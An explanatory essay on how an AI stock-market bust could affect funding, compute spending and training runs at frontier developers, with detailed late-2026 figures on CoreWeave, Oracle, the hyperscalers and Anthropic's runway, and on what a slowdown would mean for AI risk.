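# Would an AI market bust slow frontier AI progress, and what would it do to AI risk?

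## What an AI bust is, and how it could reach the technology

An AI bust is a large and lasting fall in the value of artificial intelligence companies, the money available to them, or both. By late 2025 the Bank of England and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) were warning of a bubble in AI shares. Whether one is about to burst is a matter of opinion. Jim Masturzo, an investment manager quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *The AI backlash has arrived. Silicon Valley refuses to blink* (2026), considers AI companies expensive but does not conclude that a collapse is near.

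A bust would cost shareholders money, and it might also change the technology. Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train models at or near the highest capability reached so far. They have improved their models partly by using more and more computing power, or "compute", which is expensive. If the money for it ran short, models might improve more slowly, and their dangers might shrink, grow or arrive later.

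### Who pays for frontier AI

Much of the money comes from businesses that have little to do with AI. The largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and, in most counts, Oracle. Most of them can draw on profits from advertising, shopping or software. Their capital expenditure, or capex, is their spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and chips. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus capex. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down*, the five companies were putting a record 60 percent of their operating cash into capex by June 2025, leaving 40 percent as free cash flow.

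They have since borrowed heavily. *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia* (Világgazdaság, December 2026), a Hungarian market survey, put AI-related debt issuance for the year at more than $500 billion. The hyperscalers accounted for $279 billion of that, more than two and a half times what they issued in all of 2025. Debt matters even more to the neoclouds, smaller companies such as CoreWeave that rent out AI chips and pay for them largely with loans and bonds.

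OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to fund them, so they sell shares. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the middle of 2026, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, and its stock market debut in November brought in about $91 billion more. Some of the investors are also suppliers. According to Muppidi and Huang's *Future in motion*, Amazon and Google agreed in 2023 to invest a combined $6 billion in Anthropic, which then spent much of it on their cloud services. Critics call this circular finance. It makes supplier and customer financially dependent on each other, and outsiders can't easily tell how much of the demand for chips would exist without the suppliers' money.

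Customers now fund much of the spending too. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. Tom's Hardware calculated in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) that serving those customers took only $2.4 billion of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill. At least $5.9 billion went to training, research and the company's own use of its models.

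A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a year, and at a growing company it is well above the revenue actually booked. For example, The Information, as relayed by Világgazdaság, expected OpenAI to take in $35 billion over 2026, while the Wall Street Journal, as relayed by *Hyperscaler-Aktien im Nachthandel* (2026), put its run rate at the end of November at about $50 billion. An operating loss means that running the business costs more than customers pay. A net loss also includes changes in the value of financial contracts, so it can be very misleading. Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, but its operating loss was $693 million. Most of the gap, as The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) explains, was an accounting charge that grew because the company had become more valuable, and it took no cash out of the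 company.

A company's runway is how long it can pay its bills without raising new money. For example, a developer that holds $90 billion and burns $45 billion a year has a runway of two years. OpenAI might burn $45 billion in 2026, according to The Information. By contrast, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read Anthropic's prospectus as showing positive cash flow of $3.9 billion over six months.

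All of this money has to be committed early. A training run, the computation that produces a model, occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The chips need a finished building and a power supply, and researchers must first settle the design through many smaller experiments. Anthropic told investors that it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described the guess about future needs as a "cone of uncertainty". If the company orders too little, it turns customers away and falls behind its rivals, and if it orders too much, it pays for machines that bring in no revenue. In September 2026, *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, found that Anthropic either could not cancel about 80 percent of its commitments to six partners or would owe the money even if it did not use the capacity.

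### Three grades of bust

How much a bust affects the technology depends on which of these sources of money dries up, and "the bubble bursting" can mean at least three different things.

The mildest kind of bust is a repricing, in which share prices fall sharply but spending on AI continues. The market fall in autumn 2026 has so far been of this kind, although seven of the largest American technology companies lost more than $4 trillion in market value within about six weeks, according to Daily Sabah's *'Huge repricing'*.

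In a funding drought, new equity and debt are unavailable or very expensive for about two years, and companies cut their capital spending, but customers keep paying for AI. The most severe case is a demand failure, in which customers also spend less on AI, so revenue falls along with outside funding.

Anthropic's figures illustrate the difference between a funding drought and a demand failure. In the first half of 2026, it kept about 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for serving, partners' fees and marketing, or nearly $11 billion in total. In a funding drought, that surplus could still support much of its research at the scale of early 2026, but not its planned growth. A demand failure would reduce the surplus itself.

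One grade of bust can also lead to another. Fakti.bg's *The AI bubble has partially burst, but the major risk remains* describes a loop that worries investors, in which falling share prices make financing harder, companies postpone data centres, makers of chips and equipment lose orders, and their lower revenue limits investment further.

### From share prices to danger

A stock market fall could change AI risk in four steps. Lower valuations reduce funding, less funding means fewer computers, fewer computers slow gains in capability, and slower gains change the risk. "Risk" here means harm from the technology itself. Anthropic's prospectus mentions new bioweapons, a destabilised geopolitical order and systems that humans can no longer understand or control. The savings and jobs that people might lose in a crash also matter, but they are a separate issue.

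Any of the links can fail, including the first. A developer worth $1 trillion can raise $50 billion by selling about 5 percent of itself. At a valuation of $250 billion, it would have to sell about 20 percent to raise the same sum. That hurts the owners, but a company with ample cash or a profitable parent may not need to sell at all.

In a comment on an essay by Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and its risks, a reader suggested that AI is unusually exposed to a crash. Progress depends on exponential growth in compute and in better methods, which in turn depend on exponential growth in investment and in the number of people joining the field. By contrast, the reader said, a shortage of money would hardly have held back the iPhone, since Apple had more than $250 billion in cash in 2017 and no good way to invest it. Todd agreed that a deep and lasting fall in investment would slow AI a great deal.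 But he said share prices can crash without investment falling nearly as much, because the hyperscalers' revenues don't swing much with the business cycle. He conceded that this argument had weakened as companies came to pay for more of their compute with debt. He added, and the reader accepted, that past spending has already secured much of the coming growth in compute, so a cut might take a couple of years to show, and by then further advances might have drawn investors back.

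A crash would therefore affect AI progress only after a delay, and a forecaster who sees models still improving six months later has learned very little about its effect. A bust could also change the risk without affecting computing power or capability. For example, a company short of cash might dismiss its safety researchers, or legislators who decide that AI was hype might drop a bill. The following sections test each link in turn against the three grades.

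### A cause of slower progress, or a sign of it

A bust can slow progress by reducing funding, as described above. It can also be evidence that progress had already slowed, since investors may sell because the technology has disappointed them. The two cases are easy to confuse because in both, people say that advanced AI now looks further away.

Rising interest rates could set off a crash. In 2026 the US Federal Reserve raised its rate for the first time since 2023, and yields on long-term government bonds reached levels last seen in 2002, according to Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026). Higher rates reduce what a distant profit is worth today. At 4 percent a year, $100 due in ten years is worth about $68 now; at 6 percent it is worth about $56. A share whose value rested entirely on that profit would lose 17 percent, even if nobody had changed their mind about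 AI. After such a crash, a forecaster should expect fewer computers in later years but keep the same estimate of what a given amount of compute can achieve. If rates fell again, the forecaster could undo most of that change.

Suppose a developer spends several times more than before on a new model, the model turns out hardly better than the last, and investors sell. A forecaster would then have to lower their estimates of both future funding and the return on compute, and cheap money would not reverse the second revision. The crash tells anyone who has already tested the model little more about the return on compute, so it would be a mistake to count the failed model and the market's reaction to it as separate evidence that the return has fallen.

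For example, suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20 percent chance that progress has stalled, and that a crash of unknown origin is three times as likely if it has stalled as if it hasn't. After such a crash, Bayes' rule raises the odds of a stall from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of about 43 percent. If the crash clearly came from interest rates and was equally likely with or without a stall, the probability stays at 20 percent.

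The cause of a market crash is seldom clear. The IMF has warned that disappointing earnings and productivity gains from AI could trigger an abrupt fall in technology shares. David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia Capital, quoted in *‘We could hit a wall’* (2026), wrote that only artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean a system that can match people across most intellectual work, would justify the investments proposed for the coming decade. If he is right, there could be a bust even if AI kept improving at a respectable pace. OpenAI's run rate in November 2026 was almost 20 percent below its internal target, and technology shares fell overnight on the news. The shortfall might mean that OpenAI's models had disappointed customers, but it might equally mean that rivals had won those customers or that the target was too ambitious.

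Share prices are a poor gauge of technical progress. In *Bubble Politics*, Leicht points out that investors overreacted to R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and underreacted when OpenAI announced its o-series of reasoning models. He also notes that many AI investments are bets against one another, so some must fail even if the technology succeeds. In 2026, some sell-offs followed good technical news. Memory-chip shares dropped after Google researchers released TurboQuant, a way to run models with far less memory, and AI shares fell in July when the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released a cheaper model, Kimi K3.

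*The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust* cites a study of 51 technological innovations of the 19th and 20th centuries, of which 37 led to bubbles. Bubbles are so common that one in AI would be only weak evidence against the technology. Anyone who would treat a collapse in AI shares, whatever its cause, as a reason to expect slower progress should also have treated the boom as a reason to expect faster progress.

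### The positions in dispute

Some argue that a bust would greatly slow AI progress, because compute and research staff have grown with investment and would stop growing if investment did. Others argue that it would barely affect the pace. Leicht, writing soon after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, argued that most of the money for the next few years of data centres was already committed.

Some people expect a bust to lower risk by buying time for safety research and legislation. This resembles Amodei's case for developers to deliberately "slow down enough to navigate it safely", though he was not recommending a crash. Others expect a bust to raise risk by weakening safeguards. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled staff. A company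 in trouble might well protect the work that brings in revenue over safety research.

Predicting how a bust would affect the pace of AI progress does not settle how it would affect risk. Leicht expects progress to survive a bust but policymakers to stop listening to warnings about AI, which would leave the technology advancing with less oversight than before. Someone who expects a sharp slowdown may still doubt that it would make anyone safer, because idle chips and untried methods could build up into an overhang that allowed a sudden catch-up once money returned.

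## How a fall in share prices reaches spending on computers

A fall in a company's share price can reduce what it spends on computers, even though no money leaves its accounts. New shares raise less money, lenders want more interest and stricter terms, suppliers become less able to help their customers pay, and shareholders press the board to spend less. Each channel affects different companies, and some work within days while others take a year or more. The sell-off of autumn 2026 is an early test of these channels.

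### The sell-off

The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, peaked on 6 October 2026. In mid-October, a chart of CoreWeave's rising bond yields spread on social media, and the slump in its shares and bonds contributed to a worldwide sell-off in AI stocks, according to Investing News Network. CoreWeave's shares fell more than 40 percent in the month to 10 November, according to CNA's *CoreWeave raises revenue forecast as AI demand defies growing doubts* (2026). By 20 November the S&P 500 had fallen 11.6 percent, according to Wall Street Journal figures reported by Fakti.bg. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, was 48 percent below its peak for the year, and the memory-chip maker Micron was 53 percent below.

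Most hyperscalers fell less. Microsoft was about 13 percent below its high on 20 November, and Meta had lost almost a fifth of its value in a month, according to *Alphabet Aktie, Amazon Aktie, Microsoft Aktie* (2026), a German market report. Oracle, which has paid for much of its building with debt, was the exception. Its shares were down about 47 percent for the year by early December.

Part of the fall had little to do with the cost of data centres. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November over a personal scandal and returned on 23 November. CoreWeave's shares rose 22 percent that day, and the S&P 500 then had its best week since April 2025. Shares had not fully recovered by 3 December, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue was short of its target. In overnight trading CoreWeave lost 7.1 percent and Oracle 4.7 percent, while the other four hyperscalers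 lost between 1.7 and 2.5 percent, according to *Hyperscaler-Aktien im Nachthandel*. All six were reacting to the same news over the same few hours, so these figures are a fairer comparison than falls measured from different peaks.

### Selling new shares

A lower valuation immediately makes it more expensive for a company to raise money by selling new shares, but this matters only to companies that need to do so, mainly the private developers and the most indebted builders.

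Oracle, one of those builders, told investors on 28 October that it would limit the new financing it sought up to its 2030 fiscal year. Within about a week it had sold $20 billion of shares and bonds and reached that limit, according to a Yahoo Finance report summarised in *Oracle Anleihen*. Oracle could exceed the limit, but that would anger the shareholders it was meant to reassure. Oracle says its contract to build data centres for OpenAI is fully funded, so the limit would restrict later projects first.

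OpenAI's lower valuation matters less than the smaller amount it is trying to raise. It had hoped to raise money at a valuation of $1.4 trillion and is now seeking $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to a Bloomberg report cited in cash.ch's *OpenAI schafft interne Umsatzziele nicht*. At the lower valuation, the existing owners must give up 1.6 percent of the company instead of 1.4 percent to raise $20 billion, which is hardly a reason to build less. But OpenAI has also reduced the amount it is asking for and is struggling to complete the round, according to *KI-Schock über Nacht*. Investors who have lost confidence may not invest even at a slightly lower price.

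Investors still funded some developers. Anthropic raised its $91 billion on 19 November, and the Nasdaq, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.3 percent the next day, according to an AFP report in The Standard (2026). A developer that was about to raise money when the market fell might have to change its plans within weeks, while one that had just raised it could carry on for a year or more.

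### Borrowing at higher yields

A bond pays fixed interest on its face value, so its yield, the return to someone who buys it today, rises when its price falls. CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 pay 9.75 percent. By 25 November they had dropped to about 74 cents on the dollar and their yield had reached almost 18 percent, according to Tradeweb data cited by Reuters in *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* (Business Standard). CoreWeave still pays 9.75 percent on those bonds but would have to offer roughly 18 percent on similar new ones, so the higher yield raises its interest costs only when it borrows again.

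CoreWeave has to borrow again soon. About $4.4 billion of its debt falls due by the end of 2026 and another $6.2 billion in 2027, according to *Die Aktien feiern, der Kreditmarkt warnt* (2026). Refinancing the 2027 debt at 18 percent instead of 9.75 percent would add about $0.5 billion a year to its interest bill, which was already $846 million in the third quarter, or 23 percent of revenue. CoreWeave needs far more money for new construction than for repayment. It plans capital spending of $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026, on revenue of about $13 billion.

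Yields have risen by very different amounts for different borrowers. A bond's spread is the extra yield that investors demand over a safer bond. *Oracle Anleihe* (2026) reports how the median spread changed in the three months to 2 December across 110 bonds, using data from LSEG, a financial data company:

| Borrower | Rise in spread (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| CoreWeave (four unsecured bonds) | 5.57 |
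| Oracle | 1.78 |
| Data-centre projects | 1.18 |
| Chipmakers | 0.30 |
| Large cloud companies | 0.18 |

For a large cloud company that borrows $50 billion, an extra 0.18 points adds $90 million a year in interest. Alphabet alone expects to spend more than $200 billion on capex in 2026, so a rise of that size is no reason to cancel a data centre. Oracle's new bonds carry interest of 7 to 8.65 percent, but much of that reflects general interest rates, since ten-year US government bonds yielded about 5 percent.

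Prices for default insurance show a similar ranking. A credit default swap pays out if a borrower defaults, and the buyer pays a yearly premium for it. In late November, the premium on five-year contracts reached records for CoreWeave, Oracle, Alphabet and SpaceX. It was 13.14 percent of the insured debt for CoreWeave, 3.56 percent for Oracle and 0.94 percent for Alphabet, according to *KI-Schulden* (2026). Traders usually assume that creditors recover 40 percent of what they are owed after a default, so an insurer expects to lose 60 cents per dollar insured. CoreWeave's premium therefore implies a yearly default risk of about 22 percent (13.14 divided by 60), or roughly 70 percent over five years. The same calculation gives a five-year risk of about 26 percent for Oracle and 8 percent for Alphabet. These figures are too high to serve as forecasts because insurers also charge for bearing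 the risk. The prices are also unreliable because so few of these contracts change hands that a handful of trades can move them.

Oracle doesn't pay this premium, but banks that lend to it may buy the insurance to limit their own losses. When the premium rises, they tend to charge Oracle more or lend it less.

### The terms lenders set

Lenders can also change what they are willing to lend against. In November, CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, ruled out unsecured borrowing "at current yields", and the company instead planned a $4 billion loan at an expected 7 to 7.5 percent, according to Asianet Newsable's *CoreWeave’s Bonds Signal Cooling Investor Angst On Elevated Debt Load*. On 30 November its banks began selling a loan backed by its contract with Meta. A lender who can claim Meta's payments relies largely on Meta's credit, so CoreWeave can borrow at less than half the almost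 18 percent yield on its ordinary bonds.

CoreWeave can therefore keep building if a financially strong customer signs first. It had $132.5 billion of contracted work at the end of September and expected $9 billion in customer deposits and prepayments over the following three months. Capacity without a signed customer becomes much harder to finance. The smaller AI companies that would have rented it will probably be affected before Meta is. Holders of the older unsecured bonds are also worse off, because each contract pledged to a new lender leaves less for them if CoreWeave fails.

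A company whose finances are weakening gradually can lose lenders suddenly if its credit rating is cut. S&P rates Oracle BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating, and some funds aren't allowed to hold debt rated any lower. One downgrade could remove some of Oracle's lenders within days, even if its business had barely changed.

Hyperscalers are exposed to lenders indirectly, through leases. In mid-2026 the five hyperscalers had about $770 billion of adjusted debt, according to figures from the rating agency Moody's reported in Key4biz's *Investimenti AI a oltre 1.000 miliardi di dollari nel 2027* (2026). They had another $2.8 trillion of commitments, mostly not counted in that debt, including about $1 trillion in data-centre leases that had not yet begun. Under such a lease, another company typically borrows money to build the site, and the hyperscaler starts paying when it is ready. If the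 builder can't get a loan, the hyperscaler gets its computers late, however much cash it has. But the commitments also keep spending up in a downturn, because a company that has signed a lease must normally pay the rent even if its shares fall.

### Suppliers that finance their customers

Some builders can turn to their suppliers when banks and bondholders are reluctant to lend. Nvidia owns almost 10 percent of CoreWeave, supplies most of its chips and has agreed to buy any computing capacity that CoreWeave can't sell. Nvidia also promised $30 billion to OpenAI's funding round in February 2026, and OpenAI agreed to use Nvidia systems drawing 5 gigawatts of power, according to the Taiwanese news report *OpenAI營收踩煞車！AI股反彈踢鐵板 7,500億美元採購承諾牽動供應鏈* from 聯合新聞網. Another chipmaker, Broadcom, has guaranteed leases for Anthropic. Broadcom had the highest spread of five chipmakers in the LSEG data, partly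 because of those guarantees.

Arrangements of this kind support spending in a mild downturn, because lenders worry less about a neocloud's weak quarter if they know Nvidia will take the unsold capacity. In a severe downturn, these arrangements have the opposite effect. If CoreWeave lost its customers, Nvidia would lose a chip buyer and the value of its stake, and would have to pay for the empty capacity, probably while its other customers were also ordering less. The European Central Bank has warned that such "circular links" make AI debt even harder for outsiders to assess.

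Nvidia's support depends on its own cash and credit, so it can outlast a fall in Nvidia's share price. None of the reports on the 48 percent fall describes Nvidia withdrawing from a promise to a customer. But insurance against its default reached a record price in late November, and S&P put its credit rating under review. Investors consider Nvidia's support important. When Huang returned, Oracle's shares rose by almost 16 percent at one point, while Microsoft's closed only 1.7 percent higher, according to *Hyperscaler Aktien* (2026).

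### Pressure on boards

Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta could keep building for some time without issuing shares or bonds, so a fall in share prices would affect their spending most directly through pressure from shareholders. That pressure takes effect quarterly, when companies publish results and revise their plans.

The market's reaction to the October 2026 results seemed to give boards a reason to spend less. Meta raised the lower end of its spending forecast for the year to $135 billion, and its shares fell about 7 percent the next day. Alphabet reported free cash flow of minus $9.1 billion, and its shares fell 12.6 percent in what *Alphabet Aktie, Amazon Aktie, Microsoft Aktie* describes as the worst trading day in its history. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the quarter, less than the $50 billion it had led investors to expect, and its shares rose more than 4 percent in after-hours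 trading (Martin 2026, *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending*). But Microsoft also reported 48 percent growth in its cloud business, and Alphabet's advertising disappointed, so investors may have been responding to those figures as much as to the spending.

In Bank of America's November survey, only 16 percent of fund managers wanted companies to increase capital spending, the smallest share since May 2020. Fifty-two percent expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut within six months, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026).

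By early December, the closest thing to a cut was Microsoft's reduction of a spending forecast from $175 billion to $170 billion. Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?* (2026) reports that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said outside companies were late in delivering computing capacity and that spending would accelerate in the first half of 2027. Press reports disagree about which twelve months the forecast covers, but the $5 billion reduction almost exactly matches the amount by which Microsoft's spending fell short in the September quarter, which supports her explanation. Alphabet kept its forecast for 2026 and expects to spend more than $300 billion in 2027. Even CoreWeave, after losing two-fifths of its market value, raised the lower end of its spending plan by $2 billion.

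Shareholders have limited power over some of these companies, such as Meta and Alphabet, where founders hold special shares that give them control of the vote. Executives may also fear falling behind rivals more than they fear a fall in the share price. Lu Zhang of the investment firm Fusion Fund told Investing News Network in September that computing power had become too important for large technology companies to let a rival control it, so they had to invest "whether they like it or not".

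### What the companies spent

PYMNTS added up the latest quarterly capex in the filings of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle and arrived at $230.4 billion. That was more than double the $105.8 billion they spent a year earlier, and $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in. Only Microsoft covered its spending from its operations.

The $230.4 billion figure covers quarters that ended before the market peaked on 6 October (August for Oracle, September for the others), so it doesn't show how companies responded to the fall. Their forecasts from late October and November are better evidence, but most of them came before the worst week of selling. The next quarterly results will be the first to cover spending during the sell-off, and even that spending will mostly reflect orders placed long before.

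The $31.8 billion figure, about 14 percent of the total, is more useful for estimating how much of the spending depends on outside money. If the five companies had been able to pool their cash, but not to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings, they could still have spent $198.6 billion in the quarter, with nothing left for dividends. They can't pool their cash, so Oracle would have had to cut much more sharply than Microsoft. But $198.6 billion is still more than the $181.5 billion that the five largest cloud operators spent in the June quarter, according to *Hyperscale capex dollar is buying less Nvidia* (Chen, 2026).

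Plans for 2027 depend more on investors. Moody's expects the five hyperscalers and CoreWeave to spend more than $800 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. In the year to June 2026, the six companies generated $644 billion in cash after paying dividends. If that sum did not grow, they would need outside money or savings for more than a third of the 2027 total. Their cloud businesses are expanding quickly, so the sum will probably grow and the gap should be smaller. If outside funding became scarce but customers kept paying, the main effect would therefore be to cancel the increase planned for 2027, and the hyperscalers as a group could keep spending at close to the 2026 level. Moody's likewise wrote that higher financing costs could eventually slow spending, especially at companies with less financial flexibility.

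Total capex is also an imperfect measure of spending on computers. About 75 percent of Microsoft's capex went on short-lived equipment such as processors in the September quarter, up from 50 percent a year earlier, according to 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026). Those figures imply that its spending on such equipment almost doubled, from about $17 billion to $34 billion, while total capex rose by only 30 percent. Some of the increase covered higher memory chip prices and added no computing power. A board under pressure could cut spending on land and buildings before chips, which would reduce computing power only later, when the company ran out of room for new machines.

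### When delayed orders feed on themselves

The channels are more dangerous when they reinforce one another. Falling share prices can lead companies to postpone data centres, their suppliers then lose orders, and worried investors sell more shares. Tighter credit speeds up this loop, because a supplier that loses expected revenue has to pay more to borrow and may then delay its own orders. Investors who see several companies cutting back may also conclude that demand is falling and sell shares in all of them.

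The total cut in spending depends on how much further cutting each cut causes. If $10 billion of cancelled orders led to another $3 billion of cuts, and each further cut had the same proportional effect, the total would be about $14 billion. If the first $10 billion led to another $8 billion, the total would be $50 billion. If it led to another $10 billion or more, the loop would continue until something from outside stopped it.

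A small version of this loop began on 28 October. After Microsoft reported lower spending than expected, shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, another neocloud, fell about 5 percent in after-hours trading. Two days later, with Alphabet's results adding to the worry, CoreWeave fell 11 percent in a day and Nebius 9 percent (Moadel, 2026, *CoreWeave Sinks 11%, Nebius Tumbles 9%*). CoreWeave's bonds later fell to near-record lows. But the loop went no further, because CoreWeave did not order less. The company instead found lenders who would accept its contracts as security.

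The shortage of chips is probably the main thing holding the loop back. According to Moody's, manufacturers have already sold nearly all the memory for AI systems that they expect to make in 2027 and 2028. When one buyer drops out, another is waiting for the same chips, so the supplier loses little revenue and its lenders have no new reason to worry. Companies with plenty of cash can also buy what weaker rivals give up, and a fall in interest rates would help every borrower.

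Computing power stays scarce only while customers want more of it than suppliers can deliver. When PYMNTS surveyed 180 senior technology executives at large American companies between May and July 2026, none planned to cut their AI budget, but that was before the sell-off. A more recent and more worrying sign is that OpenAI's annualized revenue did not grow between the end of September and the end of November. The company has promised to buy roughly $750 billion of chips and computing capacity by 2030. If it had to take less than it ordered, some of the unmet demand for chips would disappear. Microsoft, which earned about 11 percent of its September-quarter revenue from OpenAI, could absorb the loss. Oracle would find that harder, because its contract with OpenAI is worth about $300 billion, its credit rating is one step above junk, and it has reached its own limit on new financing.

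## Which developers could keep paying for training runs

A developer can go on training new models through a bust for as long as it can pay its bills. Its runway in months is:

(cash + assured funding) ÷ (monthly outgoings − monthly cash from customers)

A developer's expenses include wages, electricity and payments due on compute contracts. Funding is assured only if the funder can't easily back out. For example, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes two arrangements in Amazon's accounts. Anthropic can draw on a credit facility as Amazon delivers computing capacity, until 30 months after Anthropic's stock market listing, so that money is fairly secure. Amazon also has an option to invest up to $5 billion more, but Anthropic can't count on that money because Amazon can choose not to invest it.

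A company can operate indefinitely if its revenue exceeds its spending. A company that spends more than it earns can make its cash last longer by training less, so it might survive a bust but still fall behind. Matching the computing Anthropic used for research in the first half of 2026 would cost a developer about $1 billion a month, and more each year if training runs keep growing.

### How much Anthropic raised

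Reports of Anthropic's share sale in November range from about $79 billion to more than $107 billion because they count different shares. The share numbers in Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* explain most of the differences:

| Shares counted, at $83 each | Amount |
|---|---|
| New shares that Anthropic sold to the public | $79.4 billion |
| Those shares, plus shares that the founders sold | $81.3 billion |
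| Anthropic's new shares, plus the underwriters' option | $91.6 billion |
| New and founders' shares, plus private sales | $107.3 billion |

The private sales were worth $26 billion, and the buyers included Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to WKNO's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026). The founders kept the $2 billion from their own shares. Anthropic's proceeds were therefore $105.4 billion before bankers' fees.

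The figure of about $91 billion excludes the private sales but includes an option for the banks that ran the sale to buy 147 million more shares within 30 days. They had good reason to use it, because the shares were 45 percent above the offer price on 3 December. If the banks use the whole option, Anthropic's proceeds will rise to about $117.6 billion.

Anthropic also had money left from earlier rounds. Mowshowitz read the prospectus as showing that the company had $131 billion before the listing. Adding the $105.4 billion brings the total to about $236 billion.

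### Why the operating loss is a poor guide

Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 is a poor guide to how long its money would last, because the loss reflects the computers it was using that summer, and it has ordered far more. The loss was $567 million. At that rate, $91 billion would last about 40 years and $236 billion would last more than a century.

Anthropic spent about $5 billion on computing in the third quarter, according to BOL News' *Anthropic IPO*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that an amended filing of 10 November lists $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing. Of that sum, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months from October 2026, an average of almost $18 billion a quarter, which is about three and a half times the third-quarter spending on computing. Anthropic expects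 to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, so its obligations would average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 until then.

A rough estimate of the runway must also include Anthropic's other costs. Its adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was about 11 percent. Adjusted margins usually leave out stock pay, which uses no cash. On revenue of almost $17 billion, that margin implies costs of about $15 billion. About $10 billion of that went on things other than computing, such as wages and partners' fees. At that rate, these other costs would be about $40 billion a year.

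Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion at the end of October. The table shows how long $236 billion would last if Anthropic raised nothing more and its revenue stopped growing, and how long it would last if revenue halved:

| Yearly cash from customers | Shortfall in the first year | Yearly shortfall after that | Money runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| $81 billion | $30 billion | $76 billion | Mid-2030 |
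| $40 billion | $71 billion | $117 billion | Early 2029 |

These dates assume that the bills after September 2027 are spread evenly and that Anthropic pays them in cash as they come due. They also hold its other costs constant, although partners' fees would fall along with revenue. They are still far more informative than the estimate of 160 quarters. Anthropic could get through two years without new investment, even if its sales stopped growing. But it couldn't meet its commitments indefinitely at its present size, because covering its bills from late 2027 onwards would take well over $150 billion a year from customers, roughly twice what they were paying in October.

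Such growth is plausible for a company whose run rate had just risen by $10 billion in a month. But customers could reduce their spending much faster than Anthropic could reduce its own. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, calls this a mismatch. In June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in future contracted revenue, less than a sixth of the $70.7 billion it owes over the year from October. It has been offering discounts to customers who commit to a minimum spend over several years, which would narrow the gap but lower its margins somewhat.

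### Which contracts a developer can leave

Some of Anthropic's obligations are much more binding than others. Reuters found that 80 percent of the $518 billion total in an earlier confidential prospectus was binding, so roughly $100 billion was avoidable. The same percentage may not apply to the $900.9 billion in the November filing. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cautions that the published totals mix different kinds of commitment and are not interchangeable.

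Anthropic's easiest large contract to leave is with SpaceX, which owns the competing AI developer xAI. Anthropic rents capacity in two data-centre clusters from it for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. According to Cape Fear Advisors' description of SpaceX's prospectus, either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. At the start of December 2026, 30 months of payments remained, totalling $37.5 billion, but Anthropic could leave after paying less than $4 billion. If the $70.7 billion includes this contract for the full year, ending it would save up to $15 billion, half the first-year shortfall in the no-growth case.

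SpaceX can use the same clause, perhaps because it wants the chips for its own models or has found a customer willing to pay more. Anthropic would then have three months to replace the capacity. Such a clause helps a company that runs short of money, but it also means the company can't be sure the computers will be available for the whole of a long training run.

Leases for buildings and chips are much less flexible. Anthropic has taken a 20-year lease on about 401 megawatts of capacity at a campus in Kentucky, which the developer TeraWulf will hand over in late 2027 and early 2028. Another company has borrowed about $35 billion to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic, and Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of that debt. The lenders have little reason to accept lower payments, because they can turn to Broadcom if Anthropic stops paying. Broadcom would therefore have a strong reason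 to help Anthropic stay in business.

Anthropic has warned investors that tighter credit for its partners could also delay or reduce the capacity it has ordered. If Anthropic pays only once capacity arrives, a delay would postpone its bills. In a funding shortage, its cash could therefore last longer while its training slowed down.

### The danger of buying too early

Early in 2026, Dario Amodei explained in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, how ordering too many computers too soon could ruin a developer. Anthropic's annualised revenue was roughly $10 billion and had been growing about tenfold a year. Two more years of such growth would take it to $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027.

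In Amodei's example, a developer that trusted this trend could order $1 trillion of computing a year, starting at the end of 2027, but would have to commit for five years, or $5 trillion in all. If revenue then came to $800 billion instead of $1 trillion, he said, "no hedge on earth" could save the company from bankruptcy. If revenue grew fivefold instead of tenfold, it would be $250 billion, a quarter of each year's bill. Anthropic therefore ordered less computing than it would need if the trend continued, and accepted that it might have to turn customers away.

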